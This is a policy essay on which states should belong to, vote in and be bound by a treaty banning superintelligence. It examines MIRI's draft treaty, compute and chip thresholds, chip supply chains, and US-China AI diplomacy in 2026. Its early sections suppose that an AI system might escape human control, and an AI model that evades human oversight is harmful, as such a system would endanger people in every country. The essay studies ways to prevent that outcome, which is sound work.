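# Membership rules for international institutions that ban dangerous AI capabilities

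## What a membership rule decides, and where AI diplomacy stands

An international ban on dangerous AI capabilities is a treaty in which states promise not to train AI systems beyond some level of power, and to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. Such a ban usually targets superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. It usually works by limiting frontier training, the training of systems at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones. Any such treaty needs a membership rule to decide which states may join, which members can vote, and how the treaty affects everyone else.

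A treaty binds only the states that accept it, which are called its parties. A state that has not accepted it, whether because it refused or because it was not invited, is a non-party and has no obligations under the treaty. Many agreements still work when some states stay out. Two countries can lower tariffs on each other's goods, for example, without a third taking part. But if supporters of a ban on superintelligence are right about the danger, the ban would have to restrain even non-parties, which it cannot bind, because a system that escaped human control would harm people in every country, regardless of which country built it.

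In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, they estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They give these figures in passing and concede that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence. Still, the halt they have in mind might need to last decades, and even doubling both estimates would leave them far short of that.

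### What the MIRI draft prohibits

The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards catastrophe as the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. In November 2025 they published the full text of an example treaty, a private proposal for which they say the political will does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* goes through the treaty's fifteen articles one by one. The treaty is useful here because its membership rules are definite.

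The draft regulates AI development mainly through training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It prohibits training runs above a compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report the run, obtain approval and train under supervision. Below 10^22 FLOP, they need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model.

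These limits are low by industry standards. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they class as near the frontier, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft would therefore forbid anyone to repeat training runs that companies had already completed. The limits are cautious because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better training methods (algorithmic progress) reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year.

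A limit on computation is hard to enforce without also limiting the hardware that performs it. The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA with three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many.

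A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of limit work together. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. If training used half of that capacity, sixteen chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Lower-precision arithmetic might halve both times. An unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the reporting threshold undetected, but it would take years to reach the prohibited level unless its owner linked it with many others. The draft also restricts research on such distributed training.

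### Four decisions inside one rule

The question of who should belong covers at least four separate questions: whom the treaty binds, who decides, who receives the benefits, and whom the members may act against.

The MIRI draft treats obligations conventionally. Each party promises not to develop superintelligence, not to train above the prohibited thresholds, and not to let anyone within its jurisdiction do either. The ban therefore applies to companies through the states where they operate. A party has no duty to enforce the ban on non-parties, but Article I requires it to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to that end.

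A much smaller Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, makes decisions by unanimous consensus. It approves short-notice inspections, sets budgets, appoints the head of a technical body and can veto what that body does. Amendments also need the Council's consensus. American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve any supervised training run, whichever party's territory it is in. A third country that joined would accept the whole prohibition without a vote on changing it, although its representatives would help to staff the division that controls research. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects where power over AI lies and because a treaty can adapt faster when few states must agree to change it. They would also let the Council admit other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

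A treaty can withhold votes from non-members more easily than it can withhold benefits. Its main benefit, a world in which nobody builds a superintelligence, would reach Brazil or Nigeria whether or not they joined. Members can withhold only secondary benefits, such as the proposed inducements of security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A treaty could also share these with everyone. Whether it should depends on whether the drafters see them as a reward for joining or as compensation for restraint.

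The draft's enforcement provisions reach furthest beyond its own membership. Article XII lets parties act against any "state or actor" on credible evidence of an attempt to develop superintelligence, including a government that has not joined the treaty and has no obligations under it. The measures begin with trade and asset restrictions and visa bans, and extend to targeted cyber or military operations if other methods fail. The parties can agree among themselves when to tolerate such operations, but their agreement cannot by itself take away a non-party's rights under other law.

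Separating the four decisions shows that capability-limited membership, the idea that a treaty should admit only states able to build the most capable systems, can mean two things. On a strict reading, the other states stay outside and have no obligations. On a looser reading, every state may join and accept the ban, but only the capable ones run it. The MIRI draft fits the looser reading because two states govern, the coalition aims for global participation, and enforcement extends to anyone. An objection to one version may not apply to the other. The strict version's defect is that it leaves near-frontier states (those whose developers trail the leaders but could reach today's frontier within a few years) free to train, while the looser one's is that it asks governments to obey rules on which they have no vote.

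### Tests for states, thresholds for conduct

A membership test assesses a state by criteria such as whether it hosts frontier AI developers, has enough chips, or makes the machines that produce them. A compute threshold applies to a training run, regardless of which country the data centre is in.

A membership requirement and a limit on training are easy to confuse because both can use the same number. Suppose a treaty admitted only states on whose territory someone had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. The figure would look like a limit on training but would serve as a condition of membership. Togo would be excluded, and would remain free to host the kind of training run that members had given up. Under the MIRI draft, Togo could join. The ban would have almost no effect on it at first, but would start to matter when a developer came looking for somewhere else to build.

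Mistakes in the two instruments also have different remedies. If a compute threshold is too high, every party may lawfully train something dangerous, but the members can fix this themselves. In the MIRI draft, the technical body updates the thresholds, and its head can make an emergency change that lasts up to thirty days without Council approval. If a membership test wrongly leaves out a capable state, the members cannot bind that state without its consent.

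This difference matters more as algorithms improve. A dangerous system then needs less compute, so the threshold should be lowered, and more states will probably be able to build one. An existing body can decide to lower the threshold, but adding a state would require negotiating with that state just when it had acquired a capability it could demand large concessions to give up.

The case against testing states is not decisive. A universal threshold is only as good as the monitoring behind it, and inspectors would have to be able to look for chips in every country. A short list of members means fewer governments to persuade and fewer sites to inspect at the outset. But lower cost and greater speed are better reasons to start with a few states than to shut the others out.

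### The candidate memberships

Five answers to the membership question recur, and some of them could follow one another in time.

- **The United States and China first:** the two countries with most frontier development agree on limits and then bring in the rest, as in the MIRI draft.
- **A coalition of democracies:** states with similar political systems set rules among themselves and deal with China as a group.
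- **Supplier states:** membership goes to the states that control an input frontier training needs, such as chip design, chip fabrication, lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon) or memory.
- **Middle powers first:** states with economic or diplomatic weight, other than the United States and China, commit themselves before the two leaders do.
- **All states:** the treaty is open to every government and aims to bind every one.

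The supplier option depends on an industry with unusually few companies. MIRI notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to do so. A state can therefore be very important to a training ban even if it has no frontier developers.

### Diplomacy from September to December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no binding international ban on frontier training or on superintelligence. Two diplomatic efforts are relevant to such a ban, and none of the governments in the first takes part in the second.

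On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting rather than the prohibition it triggers in the MIRI draft. The request goes to all UN members, so it leans towards universal membership. China has separately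 proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

The Call has no legal force, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. The Netherlands did, which gives the group one major supplier state, but a treaty limited to these governments would still not cover most frontier training.

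Meanwhile, on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This matters for a future ban because the MIRI draft depends on tracking chips and controlling their sale. Later that week, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House account reported in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

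On 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's next meeting would advance the US-China dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to trade practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Accounts differ on what they agreed. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Bessent reported a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. No written statement from the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on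 human control of military SI*. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or a military limit.

When one side describes a commitment on television and the other leaves it out of its readout, the commitment is best treated as a statement of intent. Even taken at face value, the military understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and would not stop either country from training a more powerful system.

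Both governments also kept competing over hardware. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. American consent to a universal institution therefore looks unlikely for now. A bilateral arrangement looks more plausible, but the bilateral talks have so far avoided limits on training.

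The US government has also sought commitments from companies. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing Reuters, reported that firms that had signed an accord with the administration met in early December and agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal control standards by 31 January 2027. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took part. These promises by American firms to their own government do not bind other states or their developers.

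MIRI sketches a path from ordinary diplomacy to its treaty. The incident channel resembles one of the early steps, which is secure communication between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. In the same stage, the two governments would disclose the capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after that. The public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting contain no agreement to disclose hardware or give notice of training runs.

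## When one state's capacity for harm depends on others

Few states could build frontier AI from their own resources. Most rely on chips made in other countries (supply) and on capability that passes from one country to another, as when their developers learn from foreign research (spillover). How much a state would gain from a more powerful system also depends on how advanced its rivals are (relative position). Drafters who assess each state in isolation may therefore leave out a state that matters or spend effort recruiting one that does not.

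### Who makes AI chips

Several companies help make each AI chip. One designs the processor, and another fabricates it with lithography machines. Others make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Data-centre owners then use the finished chips themselves or rent them to customers over the internet (cloud access).

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the draft treaty, says that TSMC makes almost all of the world's AI processors in only a couple of plants.

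Market trackers measure some of the other steps, but not always for AI chips alone. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) covers contract chipmaking, which means making chips that other firms design, and The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) adds the shares of TSMC's competitors. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimates for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Data on who buys this memory can roughly substitute for data on chip design, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* reports an analyst's forecast of the buyers for 2027.

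| Input | Leading companies | Home | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design (forecast share of HBM demand, 2027) | Nvidia 38%, Google 37%, AMD 13% | United States | Korea JoongAng Daily |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography (for printing small enough transistors) | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands | MIRI Technical Governance Team |
| Fabrication (share of contract chipmaking, second quarter of 2026) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Taiwan, South Korea, China | The Tribune |
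| High-bandwidth memory (share of revenue, second quarter of 2026) | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, South Korea, United States | EconoTimes |

The memory shares add up to 101 percent, presumably because of rounding. TSMC's figure includes phone processors and many other chips, so it probably understates the company's share of AI chip production. TSMC's overall share grew from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

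A company's factories are not always in its home country. Micron is American, but 김 (2026) reported in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중* that it is building a plant in Taiwan, with shipments expected to start in mid-2027, and plans to package high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in Singapore. A treaty to control memory might need both the government that regulates the company and the one that can send inspectors into its factories.

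China is trying to replicate each step, and the MIRI team describes its progress as slow. In fabrication, China's three largest contract chipmakers together held 8.5 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 percent in 2022. In 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026), a Taiwanese official explained that these firms had mostly expanded production of older kinds of chip while demand shifted to advanced ones. But a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less output. Evertiq reports that SMIC's revenue grew by 16 percent in 2025, though its share shrank because TSMC grew faster. Market share is therefore a poor measure of how many advanced chips China can make, which is what matters for a ban.

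Chinese companies have moved faster in memory. In the third quarter of 2026, the Chinese firm CXMT had 9 percent of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory that manufacturers stack to make HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) put CXMT's share at 7 percent a quarter earlier, nearly double its share a year before. A second factory in Beijing should bring its capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's. But most of this growth is in commodity memory. Counterpoint, the research firm behind both sets of figures, thinks CXMT's share could fall as Korean companies ship the next generation of HBM.

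An outsider needs every link in the AI chip supply chain, so members can stop it from making new AI chips by cutting off one link completely. The Netherlands alone could cut off new lithography machines, but cutting off high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would take South Korea and the United States together, and perhaps China before long. Neither step would disable the lithography machines already running in Taiwan and South Korea, or the chips already in data centres.

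Supplier states are therefore important members, but so are states that already have many chips. The MIRI team expects the stock outside the treaty to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but considers it vital that countries with very large stocks join in the meantime. Cloud access is another reason to recruit these countries, because members can check who rents their own data centres, but a host outside the treaty could go on renting to anyone.

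### How capability spreads without chips

A developer that trails the leaders can catch up partly by using their work. It can read their published methods, hire people who know how the leaders work, or train its own model on the answers a leader's model gives to its questions. It can also download open-weight models, whose developers have released the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and train them further, or it can steal weights that haven't been released.

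All of these reduce the number of chips an outsider needs, which weakens control of supply. Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, that if someone could make an existing model dangerous by fine-tuning it (training it a little further), even small amounts of compute would be worth monitoring. An outsider would then need only enough chips to modify a frontier model, not to train one from scratch.

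Spillover makes it more important that the leading developers join. If they halt, they stop their own dangerous training and also stop producing new methods, models and outputs for others to copy. The benefit is largest if they halt before releasing a model that others could modify, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

However, a halt might lead more researchers to move abroad, because specialists in frontier training would have no legal work in their field at home and a government outside the treaty could offer them jobs. The MIRI team worries about this because the group is small and a few people could make a disproportionate difference. Its draft treaty would make it illegal for people from member states to assist banned research anywhere, and would pay for former AI developers to move into safer work. States outside the treaty could also improve their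 algorithms on their own. The team thinks this could, in the extreme, cancel the members' advantage in compute, but that it would take a state with few chips many years.

### What a halt does to those still training

The danger from an outsider's AI system depends partly on what systems everyone else has. A government that uses AI for cyberattacks can do less damage if its targets have better AI for finding and fixing their own weaknesses. If the leading states halt development and the outsider overtakes them, its targets lose that protection.

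This applies more to some harms than to others. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against. Someone who mainly fears loss of control will care much more about whether any state builds a superintelligence than about which states are ahead.

What an outsider could gain also depends on the others. While American and Chinese companies lead, a third country that spends heavily on frontier training would probably come third. If they have stopped, the same spending might put it first, with whatever military and economic power that brings. The MIRI team describes how this could cause a treaty to collapse, with one state rushing to build superintelligence and other governments that still have hardware, unsure they can stop it, abandoning the agreement to join the race.

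A halt by the leaders makes an outsider less likely to succeed but raises the reward if it does. Ignoring costs, the expected gain from an attempt is the chance of success multiplied by the reward. To take an invented example, suppose that while the leaders are racing, an outsider has a 10 percent chance of building a decisive system, which would be worth 1 unit to it because others would soon match it. After a halt, the outsider has less to copy and its chance falls to 4 percent, but success is worth 5 units because it would be alone at the front. Its expected gain doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. In general, a halt makes an attempt more attractive whenever the reward grows by a larger factor than the chance of success shrinks.

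A state with no chips and no researchers has close to zero chance of taking the lead, so even an enormous prize changes little. For a near-frontier state, the chance may be substantial. Stopping the leaders slows everyone else through spillover, which is a reason for a membership rule to concentrate on them. But a halt also improves the relative position of the states just behind and gives them a chance to lead, which is a reason to recruit them as well. Barnett and Scher apply similar reasoning to the United States. They think a domestic American halt might be enough for a short time if the American lead is large, but that the halt would have to include China if the lead is small, and that it would be unlikely to last in either case. The same logic applies to whichever state comes after China, though how soon it would matter depends on how quickly laggards catch up.

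### The kind of public good a ban would be

Economists call something a global public good if every country benefits from it, including those that did not help to pay for it, and if one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. A world without dangerous AI would qualify. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), sorts such goods by how countries' contributions combine. If *q* is what each country contributes, the three types are:

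- Weakest link: the world gets min(*q*), the smallest contribution. If one country fails to eliminate a disease, nobody has eradicated it.
- Best shot, or single best effort: the world gets max(*q*), the largest contribution. American researchers developed the polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them.
- Summation, or sum of efforts: the world gets the total of all the *q*s. A tonne of greenhouse gas does the same damage wherever it comes from.

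Preventing superintelligence is a weakest-link good if a single uncontrolled system is enough for a catastrophe. Building one is a best-shot activity, so one successful project would defeat the ban however many states complied. A training ban would instead be a sum of efforts if each training run added a little to the world's risk, which may be true of harms that grow with the number of powerful systems in use. Stopping half the runs would then bring roughly half the benefit, and a treaty that left out several capable states would still be well worth having.

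Disease eradication is Barrett's clearest example of a weakest-link good, but it gives the last country a different incentive than a training ban does. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last had a strong incentive to eliminate it too, because it could then stop vaccinating. By the estimates Barrett uses, about $100 million of international assistance helped save the world some $1.35 billion a year. The main obstacles were coordination and some poor countries' inability to pay. Under a training ban, the last state outside may refuse to join even if it can easily afford to comply, because everyone else's restraint has made its own development more valuable.

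In that respect a ban is closer to a prisoners' dilemma, in which all countries do better if all hold back but each would prefer to be the exception. Barrett's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. His later book, *Why Cooperate?*, has separate chapters on weakest links and on "mutual restraint", which it describes as agreeing what states ought not to do. A training ban belongs under both headings because the weakest link determines how safe the world is, and a state might choose to be that link if it expects others to hold back.

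He also doubts that treaties suit weakest-link goods, because these goods require every state to take part and any state can decline to join a treaty. This objection would be nearly fatal if a training ban needed all of the world's roughly 200 states.

### Whether suppliers can make the problem smaller

A ban on dangerous AI capabilities probably does not need every state to join, because a state that cannot train a dangerous system cannot be the weakest link. A disease can survive wherever there are people to infect, but frontier training takes a great many specialised chips. The level of safety depends on whichever capable state restrains itself least, and chip suppliers can influence how many states are capable. If they keep AI chips away from everyone else, the number of possible weak links might fall from some 200 to a dozen or two.

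Whether denying chips requires cooperation depends on how many companies supply each link in the supply chain. One government's decision is enough when a single company controls a link, as ASML does, so denial resembles a best-shot good. If several companies compete, as in memory, any one of them can defeat the denial by selling, so the suppliers face a weakest-link problem.

China matters because it is a leading AI developer and the country most likely to build a second supply chain for AI hardware. The MIRI team judges that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. If China stayed out, the other suppliers could slow its progress but would have to assume that it might one day supply itself and perhaps others. Barnett and Scher warn more generally that countries could eventually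 establish their own chip production and so escape supply-chain controls.

A ban would also cost suppliers a great deal. The Tribune reported that TSMC sold about $40 billion of chips in the second quarter of 2026, and that its most advanced production lines were running at full capacity to meet demand for AI servers. The Dutch or Taiwanese government would give up its companies' customers, a larger sacrifice than promising not to train systems that those companies were not training anyway. Suppliers may therefore want compensation or a say in the decisions.

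A few states could operate a ban by controlling the supply of chips, but only for a limited time and under three conditions. The stock of chips outside their control must be small, China must take part, and spillover and better algorithms must not reduce the compute required too quickly. None of these conditions is guaranteed, and the last is likely to become harder to meet over time.

### Sorting five states

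Suppose that drafters are considering five imaginary states and can use the speeds given earlier for H100 chips running at half capacity.

The state with a leading developer is needed under every test. It can do the most harm itself, others learn from its work, and no other government is likely to halt for long while it continues. If a treaty cannot recruit this state, recruiting the other four matters much less.

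Another state makes lithography machines but has no frontier AI developers, so a test that counted only frontier AI companies would exclude it. Yet its membership is needed if it is the only source of an essential input, or the only source still outside the institution. If members already fully control another link in the supply chain, its membership is useful as a backup. Members want control over the state's exports, so a separate supply agreement could provide much of the benefit of full membership.

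A state that hosts large data centres might have no AI developers of its own. A tenant using 50,000 H100s there could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eleven hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days. Stopping new chip deliveries would not prevent either, so the institution needs the host state as a member for as long as the existing chips work. If American companies own the chips, the US government could order those companies to comply, but the host government would still control the building and could seize the chips.

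A near-frontier state is the hardest to classify because its importance changes when the leading states halt. While they are racing, its membership might seem merely useful, since its systems are weaker than theirs and it depends on their research. Once they halt, its membership is necessary because it is the state most likely to overtake them. Drafters would do well to approach it before the halt takes effect, when it has less to gain by refusing. A near-frontier state that imports all its chips and has few in stock is less urgent to recruit, but displaced researchers could still find work there.

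A treaty can at first do without a state that has no developers, no supply industry and almost no chips, provided that danger begins at a high level of compute. If such a state bought 200 H100s, for roughly $6 million at 2025 prices, they would take more than thirty years to perform 10^26 FLOP but only about four months to perform 10^24. If danger begins at the lower figure, as the MIRI draft assumes as a precaution, a treaty could safely ignore very few states for long. Such a state would still be a useful member, since it could refuse to host relocated laboratories and would give up little by joining.

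### MacAskill's supplier coalition

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the fullest proposal for basing membership on supply in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and eventually superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would give the project a monopoly on development by banning frontier training outside it, but the project itself would continue, with larger training runs than companies would otherwise attempt.

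The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill includes the last four because countries essential to the chip supply chain have "hard power when it comes to AI development". He expects a small group to agree faster, as happened with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation on which he models the project. Other countries and large companies could buy in later, but only countries would vote.

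The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The most important decisions, such as whether to release a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block these but could not pass them alone. If all the equity carried votes, the founders together would have 67 percent, just over two thirds. MacAskill defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join. To prevent it from taking over the project, he would divide the encrypted model weights among the founders and give each of them the means to shut down the project's data centres.

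His most surprising choice is to leave Taiwan out of the founding group, which he does to make China more likely to join later. He does not propose China as a founder because he presumes the United States would refuse. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the text, suggests in a footnote that Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps on cheaper terms in return for providing chip factories.

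Denying Taiwan a founder's powers is awkward in a plan that relies on controlling supply, because most of the world's AI chips come from there. The other founders could still put pressure on TSMC, which needs Dutch machines, and on its customers, who need Korean memory. But Taiwan supplies so much that its government has good reason to demand more than a discount. The plan also gives Taiwan a lower status for the sake of Chinese participation that may never happen.

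China's position is a more serious weakness. MacAskill acknowledges that his proposal carries a greater risk of racing or conflict with China than a UN-led project would. His inducements for states that stop frontier training, including a share of the equity and access to AI products, may appeal to countries with little prospect of building AGI themselves. They are less likely to satisfy China, which has leading developers and a growing chip industry and would have to accept an American-controlled monopoly.

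He concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put some international check on AGI. In a footnote, he writes that he has become more hesitant about such a project since first drafting the proposal, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve the problem of making AI do what its developers intend.

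Someone designing a halt could borrow MacAskill's idea of including suppliers as founders, but not his whole membership list. His members would need approval only for training runs above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training outright. More importantly, his project would keep advancing, which would make it harder for outsiders to overtake it. Members of a halt would stop advancing, and they would have no profits from new frontier systems to pay others for restraint. The absence of China and other near-frontier states would therefore be a larger risk for them than for his project.

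## Testing which states can build the most capable systems

Capability-limited membership needs a test of which states are capable. Drafters could consider the models a country's developers have already trained, the chips and data centres on its territory, the firms under its jurisdiction, or its ability to build frontier systems within a set time. The United States and China would pass any reasonable version of each test. For most other states, membership would depend on which test the drafters choose and what threshold they set.

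### Models already trained

Past training leaves a public record, at least when developers publish their models. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also uses a test based on past actions, reserving a special status for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Many public counts of AI models use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks models and hardware. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses the same data for the lowest threshold in this table.

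| Training compute above | Where developers had trained such a model | Date of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 20 countries and territories, including Bulgaria, Israel, Singapore and Ukraine | August 2026 |
| 10^25 FLOP | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia | mid-2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP | United States | mid-2025 |

A training run of 10^23 FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). The MIRI draft bans training at ten times that scale, which would presumably cost a few million dollars. Almost any government could afford that, so a membership test set at that threshold would exclude hardly any state for long.

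Higher thresholds give shorter lists, but those lists rest on rough estimates. Epoch AI found 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. American companies trained 26 of them (counting Google DeepMind as American), Chinese companies four, the French company Mistral two and the Saudi oil company Aramco one. Epoch AI puts Aramco's model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP but labels the estimate low-precision. If the true figure were 10 percent lower, Saudi Arabia would drop off the list. Another 22 models probably fell below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from a model's scores on standard tests, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

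A single company can determine whether a state qualifies. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train Mistral Large 2, enough to qualify France at a threshold of 10^25 but not 10^26. At the higher threshold, France's membership could depend on how much compute Mistral used to train Mistral Large 4, which it released in October 2026.

A test based on compute records can also miss capable developers. A country whose only developer was DeepSeek would have failed the test at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although Scher and colleagues class DeepSeek's R1 model as near the frontier.

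Drafters could avoid this by measuring capability directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI reports that, by this measure, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. A rule that admitted only states whose developers built the best system would therefore make the United States the treaty's only member.

### Chips on a state's territory

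An advantage of counting hardware is that it can be done before anyone trains a dangerous model. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Other estimates for China are higher. In May 2025 Epoch AI used a database of known computing clusters to put the Chinese share at 15 percent and the American share at about three quarters. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites similar figures and puts the European Union's share at 5 percent. The cluster database is far from complete, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. China's share also depends on whether one counts chips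 or computing power. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's import data, China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power.

None of this puts China's membership in doubt, but counting chips instead of operations could decide whether a state near the cut-off qualifies.

Inspectors would also have trouble finding out how much compute a territory holds. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

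The drafters would have to decide whether planned data centres count towards a state's computing capacity. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists 39.7 million H100-equivalents for the United States alone. That is more than twice the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives for the whole world, presumably because TRG's figure includes planned sites.

### Firms under a state's jurisdiction

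The American company Oracle has a data centre in Batam, Indonesia, and its tenants are probably Chinese, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. A test based on territory would credit the data centre's chips to Indonesia, one based on ownership would credit them to the United States, and one based on use would credit them to China.

Batam hosts a small share of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Among the overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants that Epoch AI tracks, three in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 percent of the compute. ChinaTalk estimates, using numbers it calls illustrative, that chips rented abroad supply a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. Malaysia could therefore qualify as a capable state largely because of Chinese demand.

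The American chip rule of 16 November 2026 deals with this by classifying tenants by their ultimate owner. Suppliers need a licence to ship chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies with a Chinese parent access to more than roughly 760 H100s. A treaty could classify firms in the same way, so that compute rented in Johor by a Chinese company would count towards China.

A company's nationality is sometimes unclear. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro, a model from Google DeepMind, under the United Kingdom, although DeepMind's parent company is American. Britain therefore has a frontier developer if the test uses the country where the laboratory is based, but it may have none if the test uses the parent company's country.

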